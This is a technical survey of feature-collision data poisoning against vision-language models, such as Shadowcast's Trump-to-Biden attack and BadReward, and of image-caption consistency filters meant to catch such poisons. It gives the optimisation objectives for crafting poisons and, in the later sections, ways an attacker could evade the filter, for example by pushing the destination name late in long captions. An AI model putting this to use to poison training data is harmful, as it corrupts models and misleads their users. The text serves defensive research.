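# Image–caption consistency checks for detecting feature-collision poisons in multimodal training data

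## How a feature-collision poison is made and why its caption is true

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker plants examples in a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. Models that handle images and text together are easy targets because their developers collect image–caption pairs from web crawls, public datasets and outside suppliers, and cannot vouch for every source. A feature-collision poison is a planted photograph with a change that is too small for people to notice but makes a neural network represent the photograph as if it showed something else. Its caption correctly describes what people see.

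One possible defence is an image–caption consistency check, in which the defender uses a network to score how well each image matches its caption and discards low-scoring pairs before training. The attacked network represents a feature-collision image as something other than what people see in it, so the result depends heavily on which network does the scoring.

### Encoders, embeddings and vision-language models

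A vision encoder is a neural network that converts an image's pixels into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. That vector is the image's embedding, and researchers often call its numbers features. The encoder is trained to give images with similar content similar embeddings. Two photographs of the same politician, taken years apart in different light, should have similar embeddings even though almost none of their pixels match.

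CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, pairs an image encoder with a text encoder. OpenAI trained the two networks together on captioned images, adjusting them so that each image's embedding moved towards the embedding of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Images and sentences end up in one shared space, and a photograph can be compared with a caption directly. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

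$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, regardless of their lengths. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a method for filtering poisons out of image–text data, first scales every embedding to length one, so the cosine is simply the dot product $u\cdot v$.

A vision-language model answers questions about images in free text. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that appears often in this literature, consists of a vision encoder (the image half of a CLIP model), a large language model, and a small connector that converts image features into input for the language model. Developers adapt such a model to users' needs by visual instruction tuning, which is further training on images paired with instructions and good answers. Xu, Yao and colleagues explain in *Shadowcast* (2024) that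 this stage typically keeps the vision encoder frozen, with its weights unchanged, and updates only other parts, such as the connector or the language model. The attack they describe depends on the encoder being frozen.

### Making the poison

The attack is also called Shadowcast, and its standard example is Trump-to-Biden, in which the attacker wants a model to identify a photograph of Donald Trump as Joe Biden. Every poison starts as a photograph of Biden. A person looking at the poison still sees Biden, and the caption describes him. The attacker perturbs the photograph so that the encoder computes features similar to those it computes from photographs of Trump, but Trump is not visible in any poison. Xu and colleagues call Biden the destination concept, because the attacker wants his name in the model's answers, and Trump the original concept.

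Let $F$ be the vision encoder, $x_d$ a clean photograph of Biden and $x_o$ a photograph of Trump. The attacker looks for a poison image $x_p$ that solves

$$\min_{x_p}\ \|F(x_p)-F(x_o)\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x_p-x_d\|_\infty\le\frac{8}{255}.$$

The attacker minimises the distance between the poison's features and Trump's while keeping the poison looking like Biden. To preserve that likeness, no colour value of any pixel may change by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. An optimiser makes many small changes to the pixels, each in the direction that reduces the feature distance, and brings any value that exceeds the limit back within it. On average this took Xu and colleagues 86 seconds per image with LLaVA-1.5's encoder, so fifty poisons would take a little over an hour of computing. The attacker needs access only to the model's encoder, which is often easy to get because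 many developers build on public encoders.

The visibility of the change is partly a matter of judgement. Xu and colleagues print clean and poisoned images side by side and call them almost indistinguishable, which seems fair for a cap of 8 in 255. But their human raters assessed the poisoned models' answers, not the poison images.

A vision-language model first describes the Biden photograph in detail, and a text model, GPT-3.5-turbo, then rewords the description under an instruction to mention Joe Biden. The text model never receives the picture, so the accuracy of the name depends on the attackers having collected photographs of Biden, which they did through a Google image search followed by sorting by hand. One published caption describes the president in a suit and tie, speaking from a podium. Another describes Biden in military uniform with a sword and compares his looks to Napoleon's.

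Besides keeping the caption true, the rewording step makes it state the destination concept outright. A plain description of a nutritious meal might list the vegetables without mentioning health, and a poison with that caption would teach the model little about health. Explicit captions also help the defender slightly, because a caption that names Biden gives a consistency check a definite claim to compare with the image. Vague captions, which are common in clean data, provide much less to compare.

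### Why a true caption teaches a false association

During fine-tuning the model receives the poison image and learns to produce the caption $t_d$, the text about Biden. The trainable parts never receive the pixels, however. They receive $F(x_p)$, and the frozen encoder's output for this picture of Biden lies close to its output for a picture of Trump. Writing $\theta$ for the weights that training can change, the loss on a poisoned pair is in effect

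$$-\log p_\theta\big(t_d \mid F(x_p)\big),\qquad F(x_p)\approx F(x_o).$$

Each training step that lowers this loss makes text about Biden more probable when the features are those of Trump. When a user later uploads an unperturbed photograph of Trump, the encoder maps it near other photographs of Trump. The language model has learned to write about Biden for features in that region, so its answer is wrong.

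For the language model, the poison is a mislabelled example that pairs Trump's features with Biden's caption. The caption is true only of the pixels. A consistency check that uses the attacked encoder would therefore compare the Biden caption with something like a Trump image. If the check used an encoder that the perturbation does not fool, it would compare the caption with an image of Biden.

The trick is older than vision-language models. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used it against image classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. They minimised the same feature distance (squared) but added a penalty on pixel changes where Shadowcast has a hard cap:

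$$\min_x\ \|f(x)-f(t)\|_2^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|_2^2$$

Here $t$ is the image the attacker wants misclassified, $b$ is the harmless-looking image that becomes the poison, and $\beta$ sets how closely the result must resemble $b$. The first model they attacked was a classifier that tells dogs from fish, built from the pretrained network InceptionV3 with every layer frozen except the last. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each time with a different target image from the test set and a single poison, and it succeeded every time. Overall accuracy fell by 0.2% on average.

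Shafahi and colleagues warn against expecting such a perfect record elsewhere, since the retrained layer had more weights (2,048) than training examples (1,801) and could fit all of them. They also found that retraining turned the classifier's decision boundary by 23 degrees on average, which put the poison on the side of its correct label. The target image was next to the poison in feature space, so it ended up on that side too.

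The result was different when all layers were trained, this time in a small network on the CIFAR-10 image set. The decision boundary barely moved. Instead, the early layers changed until the poison's features were back among those of the class it visibly belonged to and no longer collided with the target's. Reliable poisoning then needed about 50 poisons, each with a faint overlay of the target image, and the success rate peaked at around 60%. Visual instruction tuning suits the attacker so well because its frozen encoder can't adjust in this way. But freezing the encoder also helps the defender, who can run it over the dataset before training, if its weights are available, and obtain exactly the features that the model will learn from.

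### What the Shadowcast experiments found

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 on 3,500 clean pairs, each an image with a detailed description, mixed with between 5 and 200 poisons. They tried four tasks, two meant to make the model give an image the wrong label and two meant to make it give a misleading account of what the image shows, which they call a persuasion attack.

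| Task | Original concept: features imitated | Destination concept: visible and captioned | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump-to-Biden | Donald Trump | Joe Biden | Wrong label |
| EngineLight-to-FuelLight | Check engine light | Low fuel light | Wrong label |
| JunkFood-to-HealthyFood | Hamburgers and fries | Nutritious meals | Misleading account |
| VideoGame-to-PhysicalHealth | Children playing video games | Children doing physical activities | Misleading account |

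The trained model answered questions about 200 photographs of each original concept, none of which had been used to make the poisons. For the Trump-to-Biden attack, the question was who the person in the photograph was. An answer counted as a success if it named the destination concept and did not name the original one.

About 30 poisons, fewer than one per hundred clean pairs, produced success rates above 60% on the label tasks. With more than 50, success exceeded 95% on Trump-to-Biden and 80% on the warning lights. Xu and colleagues also tested 5, 10 and 20 poisons, but put the start of a significant effect nearer to 30. Attacking MiniGPT-v2, another open model, took slightly more poisons. With poisons made on its own encoder, success passed 50% at around 50 poisons. Poisons made on a different model's encoder also work on LLaVA-1.5, though generally less well.

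The persuasion tasks provide less clear evidence than the label tasks because one of their baselines is high. Even after training on clean data only, LLaVA-1.5 described video games as good for physical health for about half of the test images, so a 50% success rate on that task would not be evidence that the poisons had any effect. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the answers to the persuasion tasks, since string matching cannot determine whether an answer portrays a hamburger as healthy. It agreed with human raters on 99% of 270 question–answer pairs per task.

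Ordinary quality control would not catch this attack. At every poison count reported, the poisoned model scored about the same as the clean model on VizWiz and GQA, two standard tests of question answering about images. Compressing all training images as JPEGs, a routine processing step, left the attack effective on three of the four tasks, and the attack became stronger again when the attackers simulated the compression while making the poisons. A trainer who asked the finished model about photographs of Trump would notice the problem immediately, but the trainer has no reason to choose that question, which is why there is interest in finding the poisons in the data before training.

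The success rates were measured on a small fine-tuning set and may not hold for larger collections or other kinds of training. *MP-Nav*, a paper from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, criticises earlier attacks for choosing their concepts and images at random, which often weakens the effect and can make the attack fail through dilution. Choosing both deliberately improved on Shadowcast's results. Careful attacks could therefore exceed the published rates, although careless ones may fail even without a defence.

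Preference training, a later stage in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers to the same question, is an even harder target for feature collision. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) poisoned 2% of such data for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model. One of their goals was to make the model call Trump Biden. Feature collision did this in only 12.5% of cases, compared with 2.5% for random noise of the same size. Perturbations optimised for their effect on the training gradient reached 79.8%, also with truthful text and within 8/255. Those perturbations are not designed to make one image's embedding match another's, so even a perfect detector of collisions might miss them. A check of this kind should therefore not be treated as a general test of truthful-looking data.

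Researchers have also used feature collision against reward models, which are networks trained on human preferences to score generated pictures. Developers of image generators often use these models, and many are built on a frozen CLIP encoder or a similar one called BLIP. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) target these encoders in an attack called BadReward. They take a good picture that fits its prompt, perturb it until its features match those of a picture with an unwanted element, and submit it for rating beside a worse picture. Annotators honestly prefer the good picture, and the reward model learns to favour the unwanted element.

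In one case the prompts mentioned fruit and the hidden concept was strawberries. At a 2% poisoning rate, a CLIP-based reward model scored the strawberry picture higher in 100% of comparisons, up from 55.5%. Duan and colleagues also varied the pixel limit from 2/255 to 32/255 and found that the feature distance dropped sharply, then levelled off once the limit reached about 8/255. This helps explain why 8/255 is a common choice, since larger changes bring the features little closer and make the picture look worse.

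### Mismatched pairs and trigger backdoors

Many earlier attacks on image–text models used dirty-label poisons, which pair an image with a visibly wrong caption. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (2022), for example, the planted pairs join text about one class to images of another, with goals such as boat-to-dog and zebra-to-train. These attacks worked at low poisoning rates and left the models' ordinary performance mostly intact. But anyone who looks at a mismatched pair can see the mistake, and because the image is unaltered, a decent image–text encoder should detect it too. Xu and colleagues point out that fine-tuning datasets tend to be of much higher quality than the raw web data used in pretraining, which makes a truthful caption worth the attacker's extra effort.

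A consistency check is well suited to mismatched pairs, because the caption contradicts the image and any competent encoder can detect that. When the caption is truthful, the check has no contradiction to find unless an encoder misreads the image. Papers on filtering often report both kinds of poison in the same table, but a high detection rate on mismatched pairs is almost no evidence of how well a check detects poisons with truthful captions.

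Trigger backdoors also differ in that they teach the model a response that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, such as a coloured patch in the corner of the image or a particular phrase in the question. According to Li and colleagues, targeted poisoning and backdoors both teach a wrong link between images and text, but only a backdoor makes that link conditional on a trigger. Shadowcast has no trigger, so any user who asks about an ordinary photograph of Trump may get the wrong answer. BadReward falls somewhere between the two, since it links the hidden concept to a common word in the prompt, such as "fruit" or "CEO".

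The difference matters for detection because a defender can search for a fixed trigger, which has to recur across the poisoned images. Shadowcast computes a separate perturbation for each image from a different pairing of a Biden photograph with a Trump photograph, so the images share no common patch. Biden's name does recur in the captions, but it also appears in clean captions of him.

### Measuring a filter

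Three measures are common in this literature. Poison recall is the share of poisoned pairs that a filter removes. The clean false-positive rate is the share of clean pairs that it removes by mistake. Attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the trained model gives the answer the attacker wanted, and it means little without the same rate for a model trained on clean data.

Suppose a dataset holds 3,500 clean pairs and 50 poisons, numbers taken from Shadowcast, and a filter has 90% recall on poisons and a 5% false-positive rate on clean pairs. The filter removes 45 poisons and 175 clean pairs, so about four in five of the discarded pairs were harmless. The five remaining poisons are well below the roughly 30 at which the attack passed 60% success. If the attacker plants 200 poisons instead, the same filter leaves 20, and one with 80% recall leaves 40, which is probably enough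 to do damage. The recall a defender needs therefore depends on the number of poisons, which the defender does not know. A plain similarity filter removed none of the Shadowcast poisons in tests by Li and colleagues, and it would not help at either count if it did as badly here.

This calculation assumes that the remaining poisons are as effective as the average one, which may not be true. A filter that uses the attacked encoder would tend to remove the pairs with the strongest collisions and leave weaker ones. With a different encoder, the remaining pairs could just as well be the strongest. It is safer to train a model on the filtered data and measure how well the attack still works. Li and colleagues did this for ToxicTextCLIP, an attack that works through the captions. Their filter had removed 91% of the poisons in the main comparison, but when they removed only the poisons the filter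 had detected, the attack still succeeded 79% of the time. Removing every poison reduced that to 1.6%.

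## The consistency score and the encoder that computes it

To compute a consistency score, a defender needs an image encoder $F$ and a text encoder $G$ that share one embedding space, as the two halves of CLIP do. Together they are the scoring encoder. The defender runs the image $x$ through $F$ and the caption $t$ through $G$, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two results:

$$s(x,t)=\cos\big(F(x),G(t)\big)$$

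The filter flags the pair if $s(x,t)$ is below a threshold and keeps it otherwise.

Researchers often call this number the CLIP score, after *CLIPScore* (2021), a paper on grading image captions without human-written reference captions. The metric in that paper modifies the raw cosine, and *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives its formula as $2.5\times\max(\cos,0)$. The factor of 2.5 makes the scores easier to read by spreading them over more of the range from 0 to 1. Raw cosines for real captions therefore lie mostly below 0.4, and a raw threshold of 0.22 becomes 0.55 after scaling. Those cosines came from ViT-B/32, one of the smaller CLIP models. *CLIPScore* notes that a bigger model could have a different distribution of scores, so a defender who changes encoders has to set the threshold again.

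### Why a low score needs a fooled encoder

A feature-collision poison has a true caption, so the unperturbed photograph of Biden should score well with that caption. If it does, the poison can score badly only because the perturbation changed how the scoring encoder represents the image.

An inequality from Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, makes this precise. They prove it for two versions of an encoder applied to one image, but the proof uses only the two resulting vectors, so it holds equally for one encoder applied to two images. Let $x_d$ be the clean photograph of Biden, $x_p$ the poison and $t_d$ the caption. Then

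$$|s(x_p,t_d)-s(x_d,t_d)|\;\le\;\frac{2\,\|F(x_p)-F(x_d)\|_2}{\|F(x_d)\|_2}.$$

The fraction on the right is twice the distance the perturbation moves the image's embedding, divided by the embedding's length. If the embedding barely moves, the score barely changes and the poison passes the check. For the score to fall from 0.30 to 0.19, the embedding must move by at least 5.5% of its length.

The check can detect a poison only if the poison fools the scoring encoder, but fooling the encoder doesn't guarantee detection. The image's embedding can move a long way without changing its angle to the caption's embedding, because the embedding space has hundreds of dimensions and many directions in it are irrelevant to any one caption.

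### Three choices of scoring encoder

The scores below are invented for illustration, with a threshold of 0.22. The independent encoder here is one that the perturbation does not fool.

| Pair | Score from target encoder | Score from independent encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pair, good caption | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Feature-collision poison | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Clean pair, bad caption | 0.18 | 0.19 |

Suppose first that the defender computes the score with the target encoder, the network the attacker optimised the poison against. The poison's Trump-like embedding matches the Biden caption poorly, so the score is 0.19 and the filter flags the pair.

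An independent encoder that still represents the poison as Biden gives it a consistency score of 0.29, so the filter keeps it. A better encoder, one that represents images more as people see them, will catch more mismatched pairs, but it will also more reliably approve feature-collision poisons.

A perturbation made for one encoder may also fool an independent one. If it does, the independent encoder's score for the poison falls from 0.29 towards 0.19. The filter flags the poison only if the score falls about 70% of that distance, so it can miss the poison when the encoder is only partly fooled. Independent scoring therefore depends on how well the perturbation transfers between encoders.

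The badly captioned clean pair is a problem whichever encoder the defender uses. Under the target encoder it scores slightly lower than the poison, so any threshold that flags the poison also flags the clean pair. However, the poison's scores under the two encoders differ by 0.10, while the clean pair's differ by only 0.01. This is the reason for comparing two encoders' scores instead of relying on one.

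The choice of encoder can also determine whether other kinds of filter work. Li and colleagues ran TraceGuard, which compares each pair with its neighbours in the dataset, on the Shadowcast poisons with several encoders. It removed 3% of the poisons with CLIP ViT-B/16 and 100% with SigLIP, another image–text encoder pair.

### The argument for using the target encoder

Scoring with the target encoder is attractive because the attacker seems to have no way out. The poison works only if the encoder represents Biden's photograph like one of Trump, and that same error should lower the score. The argument needs three things to be true:

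1. The collision moves the representation that the score uses.
2. The caption separates the two concepts, so that it fits an image of Biden clearly better than an image of Trump.
3. The drop in score is larger than the normal spread of scores among clean pairs.

If any of these fails, the poison can be a near-perfect collision and still pass.

### Patch features and the pooled vector

CLIP's vision transformer (ViT) encoders cut an image into a grid of square patches and compute a vector for each. They also compute a class token, a vector that summarises the whole image. The consistency score uses only this summary, called the pooled vector. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), a study of attacks on vision-language models, explains that these models use the patch-level features. LLaVA takes its features from the encoder's second-to-last layer, according to Schlarmann and colleagues, whereas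 the pooled vector comes from the end of the network.

An attacker could therefore in principle make the patch vectors collide while the pooled vector stays near Biden. The language model would then learn the false association while the score remained normal. It is unclear whether Shadowcast does this, because Xu and colleagues define $F$ only as the model's vision encoder and do not specify in their method section or appendix which of its outputs the attack matches. Since the attack succeeds, the features that reach LLaVA's language model must collide closely enough to teach it the wrong name, but this does not show that the pooled vector collides too.

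There is some evidence that an attack can change one kind of feature much more than the other. *VEAttack* (2025), an attack on the vision encoders of these models, includes a bound for attacks that perturb an image to change its class token. The patch features change by at most about $3/\sqrt{n}$ times as much as the class token, where $n$ is the number of patches. For CLIP ViT-L/14, with $\sqrt{n}=16$, that is roughly a fifth. An attack aimed at the pooled vector would thus be a weak way to poison LLaVA. But the bound does not cover how far an attack on the patches moves the pooled vector, which is what the defender needs to know.

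The structure of the network gives more reason to expect the pooled vector to move. A transformer's last layer computes the class token from the vectors in the layer before it, so if every vector in the second-last layer matched Trump's exactly, the pooled vector would match too. Real collisions are only approximate, and the last layer may enlarge or shrink the remaining difference, so there is no guarantee of how far the pooled vector will move.

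An experiment by Schlarmann and colleagues also suggests that perturbations usually affect the class token and the other tokens together. They trained CLIP's image encoder to resist small perturbations, using an objective that covered only the class token. LLaVA also became much more robust, although it uses the other tokens, and including all the tokens in the objective brought no improvement. An attacker who targets the pooled vector can also move it easily. In the same paper, standard CLIP classified images by choosing the class description with the highest cosine similarity to the image, the same measure used for the consistency score. Its average accuracy over 13 datasets fell from 73.1% to 0.0% under perturbations of 2/255, a quarter of Shadowcast's limit.

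The collision therefore probably does affect the score when the attacker ignores the check. An attacker who expects the check could add a second term to the optimisation that rewards a high cosine between the pooled vector and the caption's embedding while the patch features move towards Trump. The clean photograph already has a high cosine with its caption, so the attacker only has to preserve it. How well an attacker can achieve both aims within the 8/255 limit would have to be measured.

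### Captions that fit both concepts

Now suppose the pooled vector collides perfectly. The poison's score is then the score that a photograph of Trump would get with the poison's caption:

$$s(x_p,t_d)\approx s(x_o,t_d)$$

If the caption is "a politician at a podium", it fits a photograph of Trump giving a speech as well as one of Biden. The consistency score therefore does not drop, and the filter keeps the pair even if the perturbation completely fools the encoder.

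Shadowcast's rewording step rules out a caption that vague by inserting the name. Naming Biden does not undo all of the overlap, though, because the language model and the text encoder process the caption differently. The language model's training loss is a sum over the caption's words $w_1,\dots,w_m$:

$$-\log p_\theta\big(t_d\mid F(x_p)\big)=-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p_\theta\big(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1},F(x_p)\big)$$

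Each word contributes its own term, so the words "Joe Biden" provide a training signal no matter what surrounds them, but the text encoder compresses the entire caption into a single vector. A name appearing once among several dozen words about suits, ties and podiums may have little influence on that vector, and the rest of the caption is equally true of Trump. An attacker can add such shared details without writing anything false.

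Shadowcast's label tasks pair similar concepts, which also helps the attacker. Trump and Biden are both elderly American presidents who usually appear in dark suits, and the other task confuses two warning lights on a car's dashboard. The poison's score under the target encoder should therefore resemble that of a near miss, which is higher than that of a random mismatch, such as a photograph of Trump with a caption about a boat. A defender who sets the threshold by shuffling captions at random will expect a larger drop in score than the poisons produce.

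Persuasive captions are harder to judge. In the JunkFood-to-HealthyFood task, the poisons are pictures of nutritious meals with the features of hamburgers and fries. Xu and colleagues instructed the text model to mention "healthy food", to explain why the food is healthy and, where appropriate, to bring in protein, vitamins and fibre. One of the resulting captions describes avocados, tomatoes and zucchini on a wooden table, says they provide fibre and amino acids, and mentions a sandwich, a cup and a bottle. The avocados and zucchini make the caption a worse match for a picture of a hamburger, though the sandwich, cup, bottle and table would fit one. The nutritional claims describe nothing visible, so their effect on the score depends on whatever associations CLIP learned between such words and pictures of food.

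The VideoGame-to-PhysicalHealth captions overlap even more. The text model was instructed to mention, if appropriate, how the children are focused and having a great time, which could equally describe children holding game controllers. One caption describes the children as "fully engrossed in a soccer game", which differs from the original concept only in the sport and its outdoor setting.

A defender worried about a particular pair of concepts can check how well captions separate them without using any poisons. The defender scores ordinary photographs of both concepts against captions written for one of them. The difference between the two average scores estimates the drop that a complete collision would cause. But this requires a guess at the attacker's target, which a general-purpose filter doesn't have.

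### The size of the drop

Clean pairs have a wide range of scores, so a drop in score is meaningful only relative to that range. A convenient unit for measuring it is the interquartile range, the width of the band that holds the middle half of the clean scores. Suppose that clean scores follow a normal distribution, that a collision lowers every score by the same amount, and that the defender accepts a 5% false-positive rate on clean pairs. The threshold then lies 1.22 interquartile ranges below the median clean score. If the collision lowers scores by exactly that amount, the check flags half of the poisons. Flagging 90% of them requires a drop of about 2.2 interquartile ranges.

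Li and colleagues measured a much smaller shift on Shadowcast, where the median poison scored 0.55 of the interquartile range below the median clean pair. Under the normal assumption, that shift would put about 18% of the poisons below the threshold. But only 2% were below it, less than the 5% that random removal would have caught. One plausible explanation for so few low scores is that the poisons' captions are all detailed and accurate, while the lowest clean scores belong to pairs with poor captions.

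This result doesn't show that scoring with the target encoder fails, because the scores probably came from a different encoder. TraceGuard uses CLIP ViT-B/32 by default, while LLaVA-1.5 has the larger ViT-L/14. If Li and colleagues attacked the same model as the original paper, as their description of the set-up implies, and used their default encoder for the CLIP score, they scored with an independent encoder. The small shift might come from partial transfer or from differences in the captions. How large the drop would be under ViT-L/14 is still unknown.

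### Long captions

CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is about 67 words, based on the detailed image descriptions introduced in *A Picture is Worth More Than 77 Text Tokens* (2023), which average 1,111 words, or 1,279 CLIP tokens. Shadowcast's caption about Biden in military uniform is about 60 words long, so it just fits. Answers in visual instruction tuning can be several paragraphs long, and a scorer that cuts them off compares the image with only the opening.

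CLIP makes full use of even less than that. *Long-CLIP* (2024) tested how often the model ranks the correct match first as captions get longer, and found that accuracy grew only slowly beyond 20 tokens. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) reports that pretrained CLIP models are biased towards early tokens and summary sentences, and that these biases persist after further training on long texts.

In Shadowcast's published examples, Biden's name comes within the first nine words, which helps the defender. An attacker could easily describe the podium and the suit first and leave the name until the third sentence. The caption would remain true and the language model would still train on the name, but the text encoder would give the name less weight, or not process it at all if it fell past the encoder's input limit.

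Some text encoders have longer limits. *β-CLIP* (2025) describes how Long-CLIP reaches 248 tokens by keeping the first 20 position codes, which mark where each token stands in the text, and stretching the rest fourfold. TULIP can handle text of any length. Both require further training of CLIP. If that training also changes the image encoder, the defender no longer scores with the exact network the attacker targeted and loses part of the benefit of using the target encoder.

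A defender can also shorten the caption. *A Picture is Worth More Than 77 Text Tokens* used the language model Llama 2 to summarise its descriptions to fit the token limit, and acknowledges that this may have introduced noise and lost detail. For poison detection, the summary must above all keep the name of the destination concept. Scoring each sentence separately and taking the lowest result would preserve more detail and stop shared details in one sentence from hiding a name in another, but it would also give every clean pair several chances to fall below the threshold. Averaging the embeddings of the pieces looks less promising, since the same paper cites work suggesting that this is ineffective for long descriptions.

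### Target encoders without a matching text encoder

The target encoder can serve as the scorer only if it has a matching text encoder. The open vision-language models LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo both use the original CLIP ViT-L/14, whose text encoder is public. SigLIP also comes with a text encoder, but an encoder trained only on images has none. A vision encoder originally trained with a text encoder may no longer match it if developers kept training the vision encoder as part of a larger model.

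Schlarmann and colleagues note that some newer vision-language models fine-tune the vision encoder instead of freezing it. Their inequality implies that if fine-tuning shifts an image's embedding by 5% of its length, the score against the old text encoder can change by up to 0.1, nearly the whole difference between the clean pair and the poison in the table above. Most shifts will change the score less because they will not point directly towards or away from the caption's embedding, but a threshold chosen for the original encoder is no longer reliable.

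Their experiments include an example of this kind of damage. An earlier method called TeCoA makes CLIP's image encoder resist perturbations by fine-tuning it on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, while the text embeddings stay fixed. After training against perturbations of 4/255, average accuracy on 13 other datasets fell from 73.1% to 54.2%, and accuracy on a dataset of car models fell from 77.9% to 37.9%. Accuracy here depends on whether images match the right text, so the image encoder had become less consistent with CLIP's text embeddings for many concepts outside the fine-tuning data. Part of the loss is expected, because training for robustness usually lowers accuracy. A rival method that kept the embeddings near their original positions lost less, averaging 61.1% across the 13 datasets and scoring 63.8% on the car models.

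Timing is a further problem if the training run that the defender wants to protect also updates the encoder. The defender filters the data with the encoder as it is before training, which is also the version that the attacker's collision depends on. Later updates may separate the poison from the photographs of Trump again, as happened when Shafahi and colleagues trained every layer of their classifier. A flagged pair may then not be dangerous, and an attack designed to survive the updates may not depend on a close collision at the start.

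When no matching text encoder exists, the defender can instead compute the vision-language model's own loss on each caption, given its image, before fine-tuning. A model that can already identify both men should assign a low probability to the words "Joe Biden" when given Trump's features. This score would use the patch features that the language model receives, would avoid CLIP's 77-token limit, and could pick out the individual words that do not fit. However, it requires running a large model over the whole dataset and depends on what that model has already learned. It would help little with the video-game task, where even clean LLaVA-1.5 often described gaming as healthy.

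### Adversarially robust encoders as scorers

An adversarially robust encoder is trained to give nearly the same output when an attacker makes small changes to the input. When it is the only scorer, it tends to give passing scores to poisons that rely on such changes, even though it seems well suited to catching them.

The rival method mentioned above, FARE, shows why. Schlarmann and colleagues start from the original CLIP image encoder $\phi_{\text{Org}}$ and train a new version $\phi$ to minimise

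$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2^2.$$

For each training image $x$, an inner search looks for the altered image $z$ that moves the embedding furthest. The training step then pulls that embedding back toward the original encoder's embedding of the clean image. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), a later paper on robust fine-tuning, calls this approach unsupervised because it needs neither labels nor the text encoder.

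If $x$ is the clean photograph of Biden and $z$ is the poison, a successfully trained robust encoder embeds the poison close to where the original encoder embeds the clean photograph. The poison's score with the Biden caption is then close to 0.30, so the pair passes. The more robust the encoder is, the more clearly it belongs in the table's right-hand column.

Evidence from attacks on trained models supports this. Schlarmann and colleagues perturbed images to ruin the captions LLaVA produced with the original CLIP encoder, then gave the same images to LLaVA with a robust encoder. On CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, LLaVA scored 3.1 with the original encoder and 105.3 with the robust one. The robust version scored about the same on clean images, 102.4. The robust encoder represented the altered pictures much as people see them. These attacks aimed at bad captions in general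 and stayed within 4/255, so they are not feature collisions, but a poison made against ordinary CLIP would probably also fail to fool a robust encoder.

The outcome is less predictable when the attacker targets the robust encoder itself, because its robustness is limited. The most robust version was trained at 4/255, half of Shadowcast's 8/255, and direct attacks at 4/255 still cut its average accuracy on the 13 datasets from 61.1% to 32.4%. A poison made against this encoder at 8/255 might fool it, which would lower the poison's score and make detection possible again.

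A robust encoder is more useful as part of the model being trained. If it represents the poison as Biden, the language model receives Biden's features with Biden's caption and learns nothing false, so the pair doesn't need to be detected. Schlarmann and colleagues could put their robust encoder into LLaVA without retraining the rest of the model, and the fine-tuning that produced it took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. But LLaVA's ordinary performance, averaged over four captioning and question-answering datasets, fell from 76.2 to 65.0 with the version trained at 4/255 and to 71.1 with the version trained at 2/255.

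## What similarity filters catch and what they miss

In most published tests, a similarity filter removes nearly all mismatched pairs. It does much worse on poisons with truthful captions, catching about half of them in a test on image generators and none in a test on vision-language models.

### Mismatched pairs

*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* includes an early test of a similarity filter. The researchers paired captions about sheep with photographs of aeroplanes so that a CLIP-based image search for sheep would return aeroplanes. They added 125 of these pairs, 0.08% of the training data, and fine-tuned a CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 image encoder.

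Their filter used a different CLIP encoder, ViT-B/16, to measure cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity). Clean pairs clustered around a distance of 0.75 and poisoned pairs around 0.85, and the researchers set the threshold at the midpoint, 0.80. These distances correspond to consistency scores of about 0.25 for clean pairs, 0.15 for poisoned pairs and 0.20 for the threshold.

The filter stopped the attack. After training on the unfiltered data, 93.6% of searches for sheep had an aeroplane among the first ten results. After training on the filtered data, 1.6% did, compared with 3.2% for the original CLIP model before fine-tuning. Ordinary searches worked about as well as they did after training on clean data.

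These were easy conditions for a consistency check. Each caption was a single short sentence about one kind of object, and the two classes, sheep and aeroplanes, have little in common. The images were also unaltered, so the defender's choice of encoder hardly mattered. The paper shows the two distributions of distances and the behaviour of the retrained model, but gives no poison recall or clean false-positive rate. Li and colleagues later reported both rates for an attack they call MM-Poison, from the same paper. Their similarity filter removed 99.7% of the poisons and 4.7% of the clean pairs.

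Choosing the threshold is harder when the trainer doesn't know which pairs are poisoned. The 2022 paper suggests that the trainer label a random sample by hand and derive the threshold from it. But at a poisoning rate of 0.08%, a sample of 1,000 pairs would contain fewer than one poison on average, so the trainer would learn the range of clean scores but almost nothing about the poisons. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024) object in *Better Safe than Sorry* that the right threshold varies between attacks and is difficult to determine in advance. They also point out that computing the scores requires a clean pretrained model.

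### Scorers that have trained on the poisons

A CLIP model trained on mismatched pairs learns to give them high similarity scores, because training increases the similarity between every image and its caption, even when the caption is wrong. Yang and colleagues trained CLIP from scratch on data with a poisoning rate of 0.01%. After one pass through the data, they could no longer separate the poisoned pairs from the clean ones by their scores.

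SafeCLIP computes image–caption similarity scores before the model has learned the false pairings. For five epochs it trains the image encoder only on images and the text encoder only on captions. This groups similar images together and similar captions together, but doesn't yet match images to their captions. SafeCLIP then makes one pass of ordinary CLIP training at about a hundredth of the normal learning rate, which loosely connects the two sets of embeddings. By this point a photograph of a cat captioned as a plane is grouped with other cats, and one pass at such a low learning rate is too little to move it among the planes.

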